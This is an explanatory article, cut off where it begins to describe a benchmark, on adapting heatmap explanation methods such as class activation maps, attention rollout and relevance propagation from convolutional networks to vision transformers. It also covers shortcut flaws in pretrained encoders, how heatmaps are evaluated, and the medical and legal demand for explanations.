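# Visual explanations for large vision models: adapting explanation methods to transformers

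## What a visual explanation is, and how vision transformers differ from convolutional networks

A visual explanation shows which parts of an image a machine-learning model relied on for its output. It usually takes the form of a heatmap, also called an attribution map or saliency map, which is an image-shaped grid of scores where higher scores mark regions that mattered more to the output. Researchers developed most heatmap methods on convolutional neural networks, the standard image models of the 2010s. Vision transformers, which have since taken over much of computer vision, lack features of convolutional networks that several of these methods depend on.

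A heatmap explains one output of one model on one image, so it means little until someone names the output. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) gave a trained classifier a picture of a domed building. The classifier's five highest-scoring labels included "dome", which was correct, and "palace", and the researchers drew a separate heatmap for each label. The "dome" map was brightest on the round upper part of the building and the "palace" map on the flat lower part, although the photograph and the network were the same.

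Zhou and colleagues drew their maps from an already trained network. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, call this kind of explanation passive, or post-hoc. They contrast it with active interpretability, where designers build the model so that its reasoning is open to inspection from the start. Post-hoc methods are practical because they work on released models as they are, without retraining. The survey also divides a recognition model into a backbone, which turns an image into features, and a classifier head, the small part that turns those features into a label.

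A heatmap can be good in two senses. Faithfulness is how far it reflects what the model computed, whether or not it looks sensible to people. Localisation is how far its high scores fall on the object that the label names. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) motivates its explanation method with the case of a clinician who wants to know whether a model found a real lesion or reacted to an artefact of the scan. If the model reacted to the artefact, a faithful heatmap highlights the artefact and does badly on localisation, while a heatmap that covers the lesion hides the fault. Localisation is much easier to measure, because datasets come with object outlines but there is no ground truth for what a network computed. However, on photographs of large, centred objects, a fixed blob in the middle of the frame does very well on localisation without using the image at all.

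### How a convolutional network computes a class score

A convolutional network applies small filters to an image. Each filter is a grid of learned weights, often 3 by 3. The network slides the filter across the image, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid with one number per position, which is high where the filter's pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to the whole stack of feature maps, and later layers do the same. Because the weights are the same at every position, shifting a pattern to the right in the image shifts the response to the right in the feature map.

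Each filter covers only a small neighbourhood, but each layer builds on the one before, so the part of the image that can influence one number (its receptive field) grows with depth. The feature maps usually shrink along the way. GoogLeNet, a well-known network of the period, ends with maps of 7 by 7. The maps still keep the layout of the image, so the top left cell of the last one roughly corresponds to the top left of the photograph.

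In the networks that Zhou and colleagues used, the last steps are very simple. The network averages each final feature map over all positions, which leaves one number per map, and then takes a weighted sum of those numbers for each class. Write $a_k(p)$ for the value of feature map $k$ at position $p$, and $w_{ck}$ for the weight that connects map $k$ to class $c$. Leaving out a constant factor for the averaging, and a bias term that makes almost no difference, the score of the class is

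$$\text{score}_c = \sum_k w_{ck} \Big( \sum_p a_k(p) \Big) = \sum_p \Big( \sum_k w_{ck}\, a_k(p) \Big).$$

The second form only reorders the sums, but it shows how much each position contributes to the class score. Position $p$ contributes the inner sum, $M_c(p) = \sum_k w_{ck}\, a_k(p)$, and the contributions of all positions add up to the score. Enlarging the grid $M_c$ to the size of the photograph produces a heatmap, which Zhou and colleagues named a class activation map. The "dome" and "palace" maps differ because the two classes have different weights for the same feature maps.

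The heatmap locates the evidence only approximately, because each cell of the last feature map has a receptive field much larger than the square it covers after enlargement. Zhou and colleagues also had to alter the networks first. They replaced the densely connected final layers with the average and the weighted sum, and removed some earlier layers to keep the last maps at about 14 by 14, because finer maps located objects better. These changes lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points for most of the networks. Still, the argument from layout to heatmap relies on unusually few assumptions. It needs only a last feature map in which positions correspond to places in the image, and a class score that depends on that map in a simple way.

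### How a standard vision transformer computes one

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible. Most transformer explanation methods assume the resulting model, the Vision Transformer (ViT). The numbers below are for ViT-Base, which has 12 layers and 86 million parameters.

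The model first cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of 768 numbers, called a token. The model then adds a class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch and starts from the same learned values for every image. From then on, the model processes 197 tokens.

The tokens don't yet indicate how the patches fit together, so the model adds a learned position vector to each one. At the start of training, these vectors contain no information about the two-dimensional grid, and the model has to learn, for example, that patch 15 sits directly below patch 1. It does learn this, since patches in the same row or column had similar position vectors after training. However, when Dosovitskiy and colleagues removed the position vectors, leaving the model with an unordered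 set of patches, accuracy on a test with five labelled examples per class fell only from about 64% to 61%.

The tokens exchange information through attention. From each token, three learned linear maps produce three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value. The model takes the dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key, and the result sets how much of token $j$'s value goes into the new version of token $i$. For all tokens at once, with queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, this is

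$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the length of a query or key. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one, so every token's output is a weighted average of all the values. Dot products tend to grow with the length of the vectors, which would push nearly all the weight onto a single token, and without a correction, performance suffers at larger $d$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ is the correction.

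The softmax term is the attention matrix. For 197 tokens it has 197 × 197 = 38,809 entries, and row $i$ lists how much token $i$ takes from each token. Each layer of ViT-Base runs this computation in 12 parallel heads, each with its own learned maps and $d = 768/12 = 64$, then joins the outputs and passes them through one more linear map. The 12 layers together produce 144 attention matrices for a single photograph, and people naturally wanted to read explanations directly from them.

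The attention matrices are only part of the route from pixels to label, though. In each layer the model adds the output of attention to the tokens that went in, rather than replacing them. It then passes every token separately through a small two-layer network and adds that output as well. In symbols, with $z$ for the tokens,

$$z' = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z)) + z, \qquad z_{\text{new}} = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z')) + z',$$

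where MSA is the multi-head attention just described and MLP the small network. The additions are residual connections. They let a token carry its content upward even when attention ignores it, so a method that looks only at attention weights has to make some assumption about the bypass. LN is layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales each token by the mean and spread of its own entries. Doubling a token before this step therefore leaves the result unchanged, a harmless property for classification and a real nuisance for methods that divide a score among the inputs that produced it.

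After the last layer, the model takes the class token, normalises it, and applies a linear layer that gives one logit per class (the raw score before a softmax turns scores into probabilities). The other 196 tokens play no part in this step, so changing them would not change the prediction. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, a benchmark of 13 explanation methods on eight networks, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) found that the final patch tokens therefore receive no gradient, and that a method built for the last feature map of a convolutional network has to take its map from slightly earlier in a ViT.

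Vision transformers inherited the class token from language models but do not strictly need it. Dosovitskiy and colleagues at first found that averaging the patch tokens instead worked very badly, then traced the whole difference to the learning rate. With a suitable rate, the two designs performed about equally well.

Averaging would restore the simple last step of a convolutional network, but Zhou and colleagues' argument also needs each position in the grid to correspond to a place in the image, and averaging would not restore that. A convolutional feature at row 3, column 5 depends only on the area around that spot. A ViT token at the same position starts as the patch there, but from the first layer on it can take in information from any other patch. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each attention head reaches on average. In the lowest layers, some heads already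 spanned most of the image while others stayed close to their own patch. In the second half of the network, most heads reached widely. Residual connections probably keep much of each patch's information in its own token, but the design does not guarantee this.

Another difference is that a transformer's attention weights depend on the image, while a convolutional filter is fixed after training. The transformer multiplies these attention weights by values that also depend on the image. When a product is large, there is no single obvious way to divide the credit between its two factors.

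### Designs that depart from the standard one

Full attention quickly needs more computation and memory as the number of tokens grows, because the size of the attention matrix is the square of that number. Tasks such as outlining objects need finer detail than 16-pixel patches provide. With 4-pixel patches, a 224 by 224 image gives 56 × 56 = 3,136 tokens, and one attention matrix has 9.8 million entries. Most later designs try to avoid this growth. Many are hierarchical, merging tokens into coarser grids in deeper layers, much as convolutional networks shrink their feature maps.

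*Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) starts from patches of 4 by 4 pixels and computes attention only within windows of 7 by 7 tokens, which cuts the number of attention weights in the first stage by a factor of 64. Every second layer shifts the windows by about half their width so that information can cross their borders. Between stages, the model merges each 2 by 2 group of tokens into one, reducing the grid from 56 by 56 to 28 by 28, then 14 by 14 and finally 7 by 7.

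*Pyramid Vision Transformer* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) introduces PVT, a model with a similar four-stage pyramid but global attention. PVT reduces the number of keys and values before computing attention. In the first stage, it condenses each 8 by 8 block of tokens into one, so 3,136 queries attend to only 49 keys. Each token still attends to the whole image, but in less detail, and the attention matrix is no longer square.

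**MaxViT** repeats a block that combines a convolution with local and global attention, according to *A survey of the Vision Transformers and their CNN-Transformer based Variants* (2023). The local attention works inside windows, as in Swin. The global attention, called grid attention, links tokens spaced at regular intervals over the whole feature map, according to *MaxViT-UNet* (2023), which reuses the design for medical images.

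Mehta and Rastegari (2021) designed MobileViT to be small enough for phones. It combines convolutions, which learn local patterns with few parameters, with transformer layers, which relate distant parts of the image. With about 6 million parameters, it reached 78.4% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard classification test, 6.2 points above a plain transformer of similar size.

**EfficientViT.** Cai, Li and colleagues (2022), in *EfficientViT*, drop the softmax. They compare queries and keys by $\text{ReLU}(Q_i)\,\text{ReLU}(K_j)^\top$, where ReLU sets negative entries to zero, and this lets them move the brackets in the attention formula:

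$$O_i = \frac{\text{ReLU}(Q_i)\left(\sum_j \text{ReLU}(K_j)^\top V_j\right)}{\text{ReLU}(Q_i)\left(\sum_j \text{ReLU}(K_j)^\top\right)}.$$

The sums over $j$ are the same for every token $i$, so the model computes them once and reuses them. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, hence the name linear attention, and the model never builds the token-to-token matrix. An analyst could still calculate the implied weights, but they would be less informative than in a ViT. Cai and colleagues show that linear attention spreads its weight diffusely, while softmax attention can concentrate it, and they add small convolutions to recover the local detail.

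### What each family of explanation methods assumes

Attention methods, the best known being attention rollout, combine the attention matrices of successive layers into one map. They assume that the model has explicit softmax matrices over one fixed set of tokens, including a class token whose row they can use. Class activation methods, most notably Grad-CAM, weight the last feature maps by their importance to a class and assume that those maps have a spatial layout and feed the class score. Gradient methods measure how sensitive the logit is to tiny changes in each pixel and assume that the slope at this image describes the model's behaviour around it. Relevance propagation starts from the logit and divides it among the units of each layer in turn, back to the pixels. This requires a suitable rule for every type of layer. Methods that hide parts of the image and rerun the model need only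 its output, and assume that its response to a damaged image is informative about its response to the intact one.

Gradient and hiding methods run on all the architectures above, but the architecture alone does not show whether their maps are good. In the other families, some methods cannot run on certain architectures because of their design. For example, attention rollout needs a class token, and the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues covers five models without one: Swin, MaxViT, EfficientViT, PVTv2 and MobileViTv2.

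Two papers disagree about why Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT. The *HiLRP* paper by Nishankar and colleagues attributes the failure to the absence of a final spatial feature map. But in the benchmark, by an overlapping team, Nishankar and colleagues checked the shape of the output and found an ordinary 7 by 7 map. The check is more credible, and it fits the design that Cai and colleagues describe. The benchmark found that the problem was the map's flatness. Over 20 images, its values varied across positions about half as much as Swin's, relative to their average. The benchmark's explanation is that linear attention gives every position access to the whole image. That can hardly be the full explanation, since PVT does the same and Grad-CAM works far better on it. The diffuse weights of linear attention seem a more likely cause, though neither paper tests their effect separately.

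The table shows which assumptions hold for each design. Its last column covers only the rules that existed before *HiLRP*, which proposes new ones for most of the designs listed below the standard ViT.

| Architecture | Softmax attention matrices and a class token | Final spatial map that feeds the class score | A relevance rule for every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Broken: no attention | Holds | Holds |
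| Standard ViT | Holds | Partly: the final patch tokens do not affect the score | Original rules fail; rules made for transformers exist |
| Swin | Broken: separate windows, merged tokens, no class token | Holds | Broken: shifted windows, merging |
| PVT (version 2) | Broken: reduced keys and values, no class token | Holds | Broken: reduction of keys and values |
| MaxViT | Broken: attention split into windows and grids, no class token | Holds | Broken: window and grid attention |
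| MobileViT (version 2) | Broken: convolutions in between, no class token | Holds | Broken: mixed layer types |
| EfficientViT | Broken: no softmax, no matrix, no class token | Holds in form, but the map is nearly flat | Broken: linear attention |

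## Why explaining large vision models became a research focus

Some explanation methods do not work properly on transformers, which matters because several of the most widely reused vision models of recent years are transformers. Developers now often build many different systems on one pretrained backbone, and those systems can all inherit its flaws.

### How far transformer backbones have spread

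DINOv3, which Meta released in August 2025, is a vision transformer with 7 billion parameters, roughly 80 times as many as ViT-Base. It learned from about 1.7 billion images without human labels. In most experiments in *DINOv3* (2025), the developers froze the trained model's weights and trained only the components added on top. The resulting systems rivalled or beat the best existing ones in tasks as different as object detection, segmentation (outlining objects pixel by pixel) and depth estimation.

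Other groups reused DINOv3 within weeks. *Benchmarking DINOv3 for Multi-Task Stroke Analysis on Non-Contrast CT* (2025) applies a smaller frozen version to brain scans and trains only a light head for each task. *DINOv3-Diffusion Policy* (2025) compares DINOv3 with ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, as the visual part of a robot controller. It also mentions OpenVLA, a robot-control model that uses the earlier transformer encoders DINOv2 or SigLIP.

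SAM 3, released by Meta in November 2025, outlines every object in an image or video that matches a short phrase. According to *SAM 3* (2025), about 450 million of its 850 million parameters belong to the image encoder and 300 million to the text encoder, and both encoders come from an existing model called Perception Encoder. Only about 100 million parameters do the detecting and tracking. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) reports that the encoders were trained on 5.4 billion image-text pairs. Other work now builds on SAM 3, for example *Adapting Segment Anything Model 3 for Concept-Driven Lesion Segmentation in Medical Images* (2026). A flaw that Perception Encoder picked up from its training data could therefore pass through SAM 3 into a tool that outlines tumours.

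Vision-language models also depend on pretrained image encoders. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the common approach as bringing image and text features into one shared space, and names CLIP and LLaVA as the models that established it. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to produce similar outputs for a picture and a caption that belong together. LLaVA passes the output of such an image encoder to a language model, which answers questions about the picture.

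These examples show which architectures developers choose for new models, not how many systems in use rely on each one. Convolutional networks remain common, and much of the evidence below comes from them.

### One backbone, many tasks

When several tasks share a backbone $f$, each task $t$ adds its own head $g_t$, and its prediction for an image $x$ is

$$\hat{y}_t = g_t(f(x)).$$

Each head receives only $f(x)$, so it cannot recover any detail of the image that the backbone drops. If the backbone puts a lot of weight on something irrelevant, such as lettering in the corner of a scan, that signal is readily available to every head.

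Heads trained on little data are the most likely to rely on irrelevant signals, and a shortage of data is the usual reason for choosing a pretrained backbone. Baxter and Germani (2026), in *Foundational values for foundation models*, call data efficiency the primary stated motive for using foundation models in medical imaging. In a few hundred labelled scans, an irrelevant signal can easily correlate with the diagnosis by chance. A test set from the same hospitals will contain the same correlation, so test accuracy stays high and nobody notices that the head relies on the wrong signal.

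A task head can learn to give a misleading backbone feature almost no weight if its training data include enough cases where the feature misleads. But repairing a head fixes the problem for only one task, whereas a repair to the backbone reaches every task that uses it, including future ones. This is a strong practical reason to examine the backbone directly.

Wan and colleagues find that most work explains the head and the features it receives, while work on the backbone is at an early stage and mainly covers the top layers. One difficulty is that a backbone outputs a long list of numbers rather than a named result that a heatmap could explain.

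### Shortcuts inside pretrained encoders

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found a way around that difficulty and used it to look for hidden flaws in widely used encoders. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin institute where several of the researchers work. The paper's title refers to a horse in early 20th-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered that the horse was responding to unintended cues in its handler's expression and posture, as *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts.

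The researchers first built a COVID-19 detector under early-pandemic conditions, when scans of infected patients were scarce. They trained a classifier on image features from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images and their captions. Most of the negative X-rays came from a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) archive, which had collected them between 1992 and 2015. All the positive X-rays and some negative ones came from a public GitHub collection with many sources.

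The classifier reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and negative scans) of 88.6%. It classified every NIH scan correctly, including 45 negative ones, but wrongly flagged 40% of the GitHub scans from patients without COVID-19. The test set held only 25 such GitHub scans, so 40% is about ten errors, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23% to 59%. Even so, a gap of that size between the two sources is very unlikely to be chance.

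To see whether the encoder had a part in this, the researchers explained similarity instead of a class score. An encoder $\Phi$ turns two images $x$ and $x'$ into two lists of features, and the dot product of the lists measures how alike the images are to the encoder:

$$y = \sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x').$$

Their method, BiLRP, builds on a form of relevance propagation called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). For each feature $k$, LRP gives one heatmap $R^{(k)}(x)$ over the first image and another, $R^{(k)}(x')$, over the second. BiLRP multiplies every entry of the first heatmap by every entry of the second, then sums over the features:

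$$B_{ij} = \sum_k R^{(k)}_i(x)\,R^{(k)}_j(x').$$

$B_{ij}$ is the joint contribution of region $i$ of the first image and region $j$ of the second. If the values in each heatmap add up to the feature it explains, the $B_{ij}$ add up to the similarity $y$. The researchers grouped pixels into patches, dropped the entries close to zero and drew the rest as lines between the images.

For pairs of COVID-positive scans, the lines connected text that appeared on both. PubMedCLIP correctly represented the scans as similar, but largely because of their annotations. The analysis didn't require a record of which archive each scan came from, which a hospital that downloads a merged dataset may well lack.

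The COVID-19 experiment does not show how much the encoder is to blame. In the training set, 2,552 of the 2,720 negative scans came from the NIH and all 272 positive ones from GitHub, so any classifier could score well by recognising the source. The researchers report no result for an ordinary supervised network on these scans, which would have helped separate the encoder's effect from the data's.

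Their experiments on photographs are more convincing. They trained simple linear classifiers to distinguish eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish, using features from three general-purpose encoders: CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. The last two learn without captions, by producing similar features for two differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same photograph. For CLIP, BiLRP traced the similarity of two garbage-truck pictures to a text logo in the lower left corner of both. The researchers then added a logo to every truck image, so that its presence no longer indicated a particular class. All three encoders responded to people in the fish pictures, so the researchers kept only the images containing people and rebalanced the classes.

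The table gives the accuracies that Kauffmann and colleagues measured, in per cent.

| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on every image | Fish, original | Fish, only images with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| CLIP after the repair | 85.2 | 85.0 | not tested | not tested |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
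| Supervised network | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The truck test changed only the logo, and only CLIP performed noticeably worse, as the BiLRP results had suggested. The fish test is weaker evidence because its last two columns use different sets of photographs, and the ones with people may be harder. The supervised network also scored lower on those, by 2.0 points. If that drop roughly reflects the difference in difficulty, 5.5 points of Barlow Twins' loss remain unexplained, but only 1.6 of SimCLR's.

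Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these habits more to the training tasks than to the data. Text in the image and faces help CLIP match a picture with its caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins have to recognise two crops as parts of the same photograph, and a person in the middle of the frame is enough to do that. This explanation fits the pattern in the table, but comparing a handful of pretrained encoders cannot prove it, since CLIP was also trained on different data.

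The researchers repaired the CLIP encoder by removing, from one early layer, the feature maps that responded most strongly to text. This brought accuracy on the logo images back to 85.0% without lowering it on the original ones. With a fix of this kind, the developers of each later system don't have to find the same fault again.

Another of their experiments, on industrial inspection, shows how such a flaw can stay hidden until a system is in use. An inspection program compares a product image with images of faultless products and raises an alarm if they differ too much. Explanations showed that one simple detector relied partly on very fine detail in irrelevant background areas. When the researchers switched to an image-resizing algorithm that smooths away such detail, the share of defective products that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, although image quality had improved. Blurring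 the detector's input restored most of the lost performance.

All the encoders in the X-ray and photograph experiments were ResNet-50s, which are convolutional, so the study documents the inheritance problem only on the older architecture. If the training task is the main cause, a transformer trained in the same way as CLIP should have similar weaknesses. Researchers have also found shortcuts based on artefacts in medical vision transformers. But the figures in the table may not apply to transformers, and the study's LRP implementation does not, because it is for ResNet-50 and transformers need other propagation rules. DINOv3 differs even more from the encoders studied, since it learns from images alone, without matching them to captions.

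### Whether larger models are easier to explain

Baxter and Germani argue that foundation models are unusually hard to explain because they are too large and deep for anyone to follow their workings, and possibly too unwieldy for post-hoc methods such as Grad-CAM. A more hopeful view is that larger models learn cleaner features, so their heatmaps match the relevant object more closely. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) tests this second view.

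The study compared 11 models: nine convolutional networks with 7 to 43 million parameters and two vision transformers, ViT-Base and ViT-Large (303 million parameters). Three datasets supplied images with the relevant region outlined: infected areas in COVID-19 X-rays, cats and dogs in photographs, and collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) in X-rays. Five methods produced heatmaps for each model. Three were based on gradients, one was Grad-CAM, and the last shuffled patches between images and measured how much performance changed.

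They scored the heatmaps with two measures of localisation. Relevance rank accuracy is the fraction of the heatmap's $K$ highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the outline, where $K$ is the number of pixels the outline covers. Dual-polarity precision, which they introduced, also accounts for evidence against a class. It averages the share of positive scores inside the outline and the share of negative scores outside it.

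Model size made no consistent difference. The largest model did best in 11 of 90 comparisons within model families. In another 31, the differences were statistically significant, but a smaller model matched or beat the largest, and the remaining 48 showed no significant difference. Most of the significant effects were small or negligible.

However, the heatmaps were so poor that the study is a weaker test than the number of comparisons suggests. A heatmap with random scores would have a rank accuracy about equal to the share of the image inside the outline, which averages 0.18 for the COVID-19 scans, 0.30 for the pets and 0.014 for the collapsed lungs. With integrated gradients, one of the gradient methods, ViT-Large scored 0.21, 0.33 and 0.023. When nearly all scores are close to chance, an effect of model size in either direction is hard to detect. On the COVID-19 scans, ViT-Large scored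 significantly higher than ViT-Base in three comparisons of dual-polarity precision, but its scores were 0.498 and 0.499, and random allocation gives 0.5.

The Grad-CAM results for the transformers should be treated with particular caution because Cedro and Chlebus took these maps from a point after the last attention step, where the patch tokens no longer influence the class score. When they shuffled the pixels of the test images, the maps for both transformers changed by 0.000 on the scale they used, while those for the convolutional networks changed clearly.

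The study provides no evidence that larger models will be easier to explain. It also does not rule this out for current backbones, because DINOv3 is about 23 times the size of ViT-Large and was trained differently.

The collapsed-lung results may also point to hidden flaws. The models separated sick from healthy patients fairly well, with an AUC between 0.77 and 0.87, but their heatmaps barely overlapped the outlined areas. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.) Cedro and Chlebus consider this consistent with models that rely on artefacts, and they recommend using explanation measures alongside accuracy to audit models. Weak heatmap methods could produce the same result, especially when the outlines cover so little of the image.

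### Medical and legal demand

Much of the demand for explanations comes from medicine. Baxter and Germani argue that because doctors can rarely be certain, good medical decisions depend more on sound justification than on always being right. A system that gives a correct answer without reasons fits badly into that practice. Baxter and Germani see this as grounds for training smaller, more transparent models instead of reusing a foundation model. Their essay discusses researchers' values and includes no experiments, so it is more useful for understanding the demand than for predicting which models would meet it.

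Medical researchers also hope to learn from explanations. If explanations of several independently trained models all highlight the same tissue structure in patients with the same disease, the structure may be related to the disease. Pathology slides are an obvious place to try this because a single digital slide can contain billions of pixels. *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) notes that heatmaps are already widely used to validate slide models and discover biomarkers, although hardly anyone has checked whether the heatmaps are valid.

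The law also adds some pressure to explain these models. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires high-risk systems to meet standards that include transparency and human oversight, as Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) note in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*. Article 86 of the Act also gives people subject to certain decisions based on high-risk systems a right to an explanation. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

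Papers on heatmaps often cite such rules, but the rules are only loosely related to heatmaps. Article 86 requires an explanation of a decision and does not mention heatmaps or any other technique. It also covers only a specific list of uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Medical devices count as high-risk under a different provision, so the article does not automatically give patients a right to an explanation of a diagnostic model. A faithful heatmap may help an organisation write its explanation.

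### Whether heatmaps help people

A serious objection to all this work is that heatmaps may not help people much. Two user studies from 2022 shaped the debate. In one, with about 1,150 participants, Colin and colleagues tested whether seeing heatmaps helped people predict a classifier's output on new images. Heatmaps helped them understand a classifier with a built-in bias, but gave no clear benefit when the task was to understand a classifier's mistakes on varied everyday photographs. In the other, Kim and colleagues used the HIVE framework to test several kinds of explanation on nearly 1,000 people. Explanations made participants more trusting even when the model was wrong, and did not help them reliably tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Both studies predate today's large backbones, but a bigger model does not in itself make overtrusting users more careful. Wan and colleagues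 also warn that explanations can affect trust for better or worse.

A related idea is that a good heatmap should resemble where people look in an image. Stefani and colleagues tested this with eye-tracking data for photographs of birds, chest X-rays and faces. They compared a convolutional ResNet-50, a ViT-Base and a Vision Mamba, a newer type of model that processes patches as a sequence without attention. None of the models saw the eye-tracking data during training.

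On both the bird images and the X-rays, the model whose heatmaps more closely matched human gaze was less accurate. On the birds, the ResNet-50's heatmaps had a correlation of 0.74 with gaze, against 0.60 for the ViT-Base, but the ViT-Base classified more birds correctly (87.6% against 84.5%). On the X-rays, the researchers compared a fully trained ViT-Base with one whose backbone they had frozen. The frozen version's heatmaps overlapped more with a radiologist's gaze (0.65 against 0.48, on a scale from 0 to 1), but its accuracy was lower (73.8% against 81.3%).

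How closely the heatmaps resemble the radiologist's gaze depends on the measure. The frozen model's heatmaps were uncorrelated with the gaze (−0.04), while the fully trained model's were weakly correlated (0.16). On the X-rays, the Vision Mamba had the highest overlap (0.82) but a correlation near zero and the lowest accuracy. Stefani and colleagues interpret this as highlighting the right regions but weighting them wrongly, though a heatmap spread almost evenly over the scan could produce similar scores.

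The comparison between architectures is also weak because each had its own explanation methods. The ResNet-50 maps were variants of class activation mapping on a 14 by 14 grid, and the ViT-Base maps came from relevance propagation on a 28 by 28 grid. A difference in the heatmaps could therefore come from the method as easily as from the model. The human data are limited too. One radiologist supplied all the X-ray gaze data, and the people who looked at faces had no task, while the models had to name an emotion. People looked mostly at the nose and eyes, whereas the ResNet-50's heatmaps centred on the mouth and cheeks. The ResNet-50 still recognised 96% of the expressions, and the mouth is surely a reasonable basis for recognising a smile. Stefani and colleagues do not treat resemblance to human gaze as a sign of a better model.

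The best reply to the objection is that auditing a model is a different job from assisting a user. Someone using a diagnostic system has one patient, limited time and a single heatmap, and needs to know whether this prediction is right. The HIVE results suggest that heatmaps are poor at this and may even do harm. An auditor can look at hundreds of images, notice that heatmaps keep highlighting printed text, and then run an experiment. Kauffmann and colleagues came to suspect a flaw by using BiLRP, confirmed it by adding logos, and then used the finding to repair the model. None of this required a user to trust a heatmap. The results of Colin and colleagues also fit this distinction, since heatmaps helped most clearly with the biased classifier.

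The reply has limits, and Cedro and Chlebus leave open whether their own measures would help experts make decisions. Auditors also depend on the quality of the heatmaps. If a heatmap wrongly points to an artefact, an experiment like the one with the logos will expose the error, and the auditor loses only some time. A heatmap that misses a flaw is worse, because the auditor has no particular experiment to run and the flaw passes to every system that uses the backbone.

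## How explanation methods are tested, and whether results on convolutional networks transfer

People who audit models with heatmaps need to know which methods produce trustworthy ones. Researchers cannot check a heatmap directly, because nobody can label in advance the pixels that a network relied on. They use indirect tests instead, each of which checks for a property that a correct heatmap should have, but an incorrect heatmap may have that property too.

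### What the measures compute

The Pointing Game scores a heatmap by its highest-scoring pixel alone. The heatmap counts as a hit if that pixel lies inside the annotated object or, often, anywhere inside its bounding box. The final score is the share of images with a hit. A heatmap can therefore count as a hit even if the rest of its highlighted area lies outside the object.

The Energy-Based Pointing Game uses the whole heatmap. If $h(p)$ is the score of pixel $p$ and $O$ the exact outline of the object, it is

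$$E = \frac{\sum_{p \in O} h(p)}{\sum_{p} h(p)},$$

the share of the heatmap's total that falls on the object. A uniform heatmap scores whatever share of the image the object covers. Contrast matters here as well as position. Squaring every score leaves the order of the pixels unchanged but moves more of the total to the peaks, which raises $E$ if the peaks are on the object.

Both measure localisation. *Explainability and Evaluation of Vision Transformers* (Stassin, Corduant and colleagues, 2023) leaves localisation measures out of its comparison, partly on the grounds that a heatmap should describe the model rather than match human judgement.

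Faithfulness measures change the image and record how the model's output changes. Deletion, also called *pixel flipping*, removes pixels in order of importance, highest first, and plots the model's score for the class as they are removed. If the heatmap ranks the pixels that matter highest, the curve drops early and the area under it is small. Insertion adds pixels to an empty canvas in the same order, so a large area is better. These tests remain standard. For example, *Learn to Rank* (2026), which proposes a new explanation method, scores heatmaps for a ViT-Base by deletion, insertion and the difference between the two.

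Faithfulness Correlation doesn't follow the heatmap's order. It hides a random set of pixels $S$ by giving them a fixed value, such as black, and records how far the class score $f$ drops. After many such runs, it correlates the drops with the total heatmap score of the hidden pixels:

$$\text{FC} = \text{corr}_S\Big(f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S}),\ \sum_{p \in S} h(p)\Big),$$

where $x_{\setminus S}$ is the image with $S$ hidden. A value of 1 means that the drop rises exactly in step with the heatmap's total. The related Faithfulness Estimate hides pixels in descending order of importance instead of at random.

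Max-Sensitivity measures stability as the largest change in the heatmap $h$ between the image $x$ and several slightly noisy copies $x'$, $\max_{x'} \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert$, so lower is better. Sparseness measures how far a heatmap concentrates its total on a few pixels, using the Gini index, a measure of inequality.

Another test replaces the model's trained weights with random ones and draws the heatmap again. If the new heatmap closely resembles the old one, the method cannot be showing what the model learned. Passing this test proves little, however. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of convolutional networks, tested a "method" that draws random noise. This method scored well because it drew new noise for the randomised model, which changed the heatmap completely.

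### A benchmark across eight backbones

Most of what researchers believe about explanation methods comes from convolutional networks. In the August 2026 benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar and colleagues asked whether these beliefs also hold for transformers. They tested 13 methods on ResNet-50, ViT-Base, Swin, PVTv2, MaxViT, MobileViTv2, EfficientViT-B1 and EfficientViT-B2. They used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object outlines, and each heatmap explained the class the model predicted.

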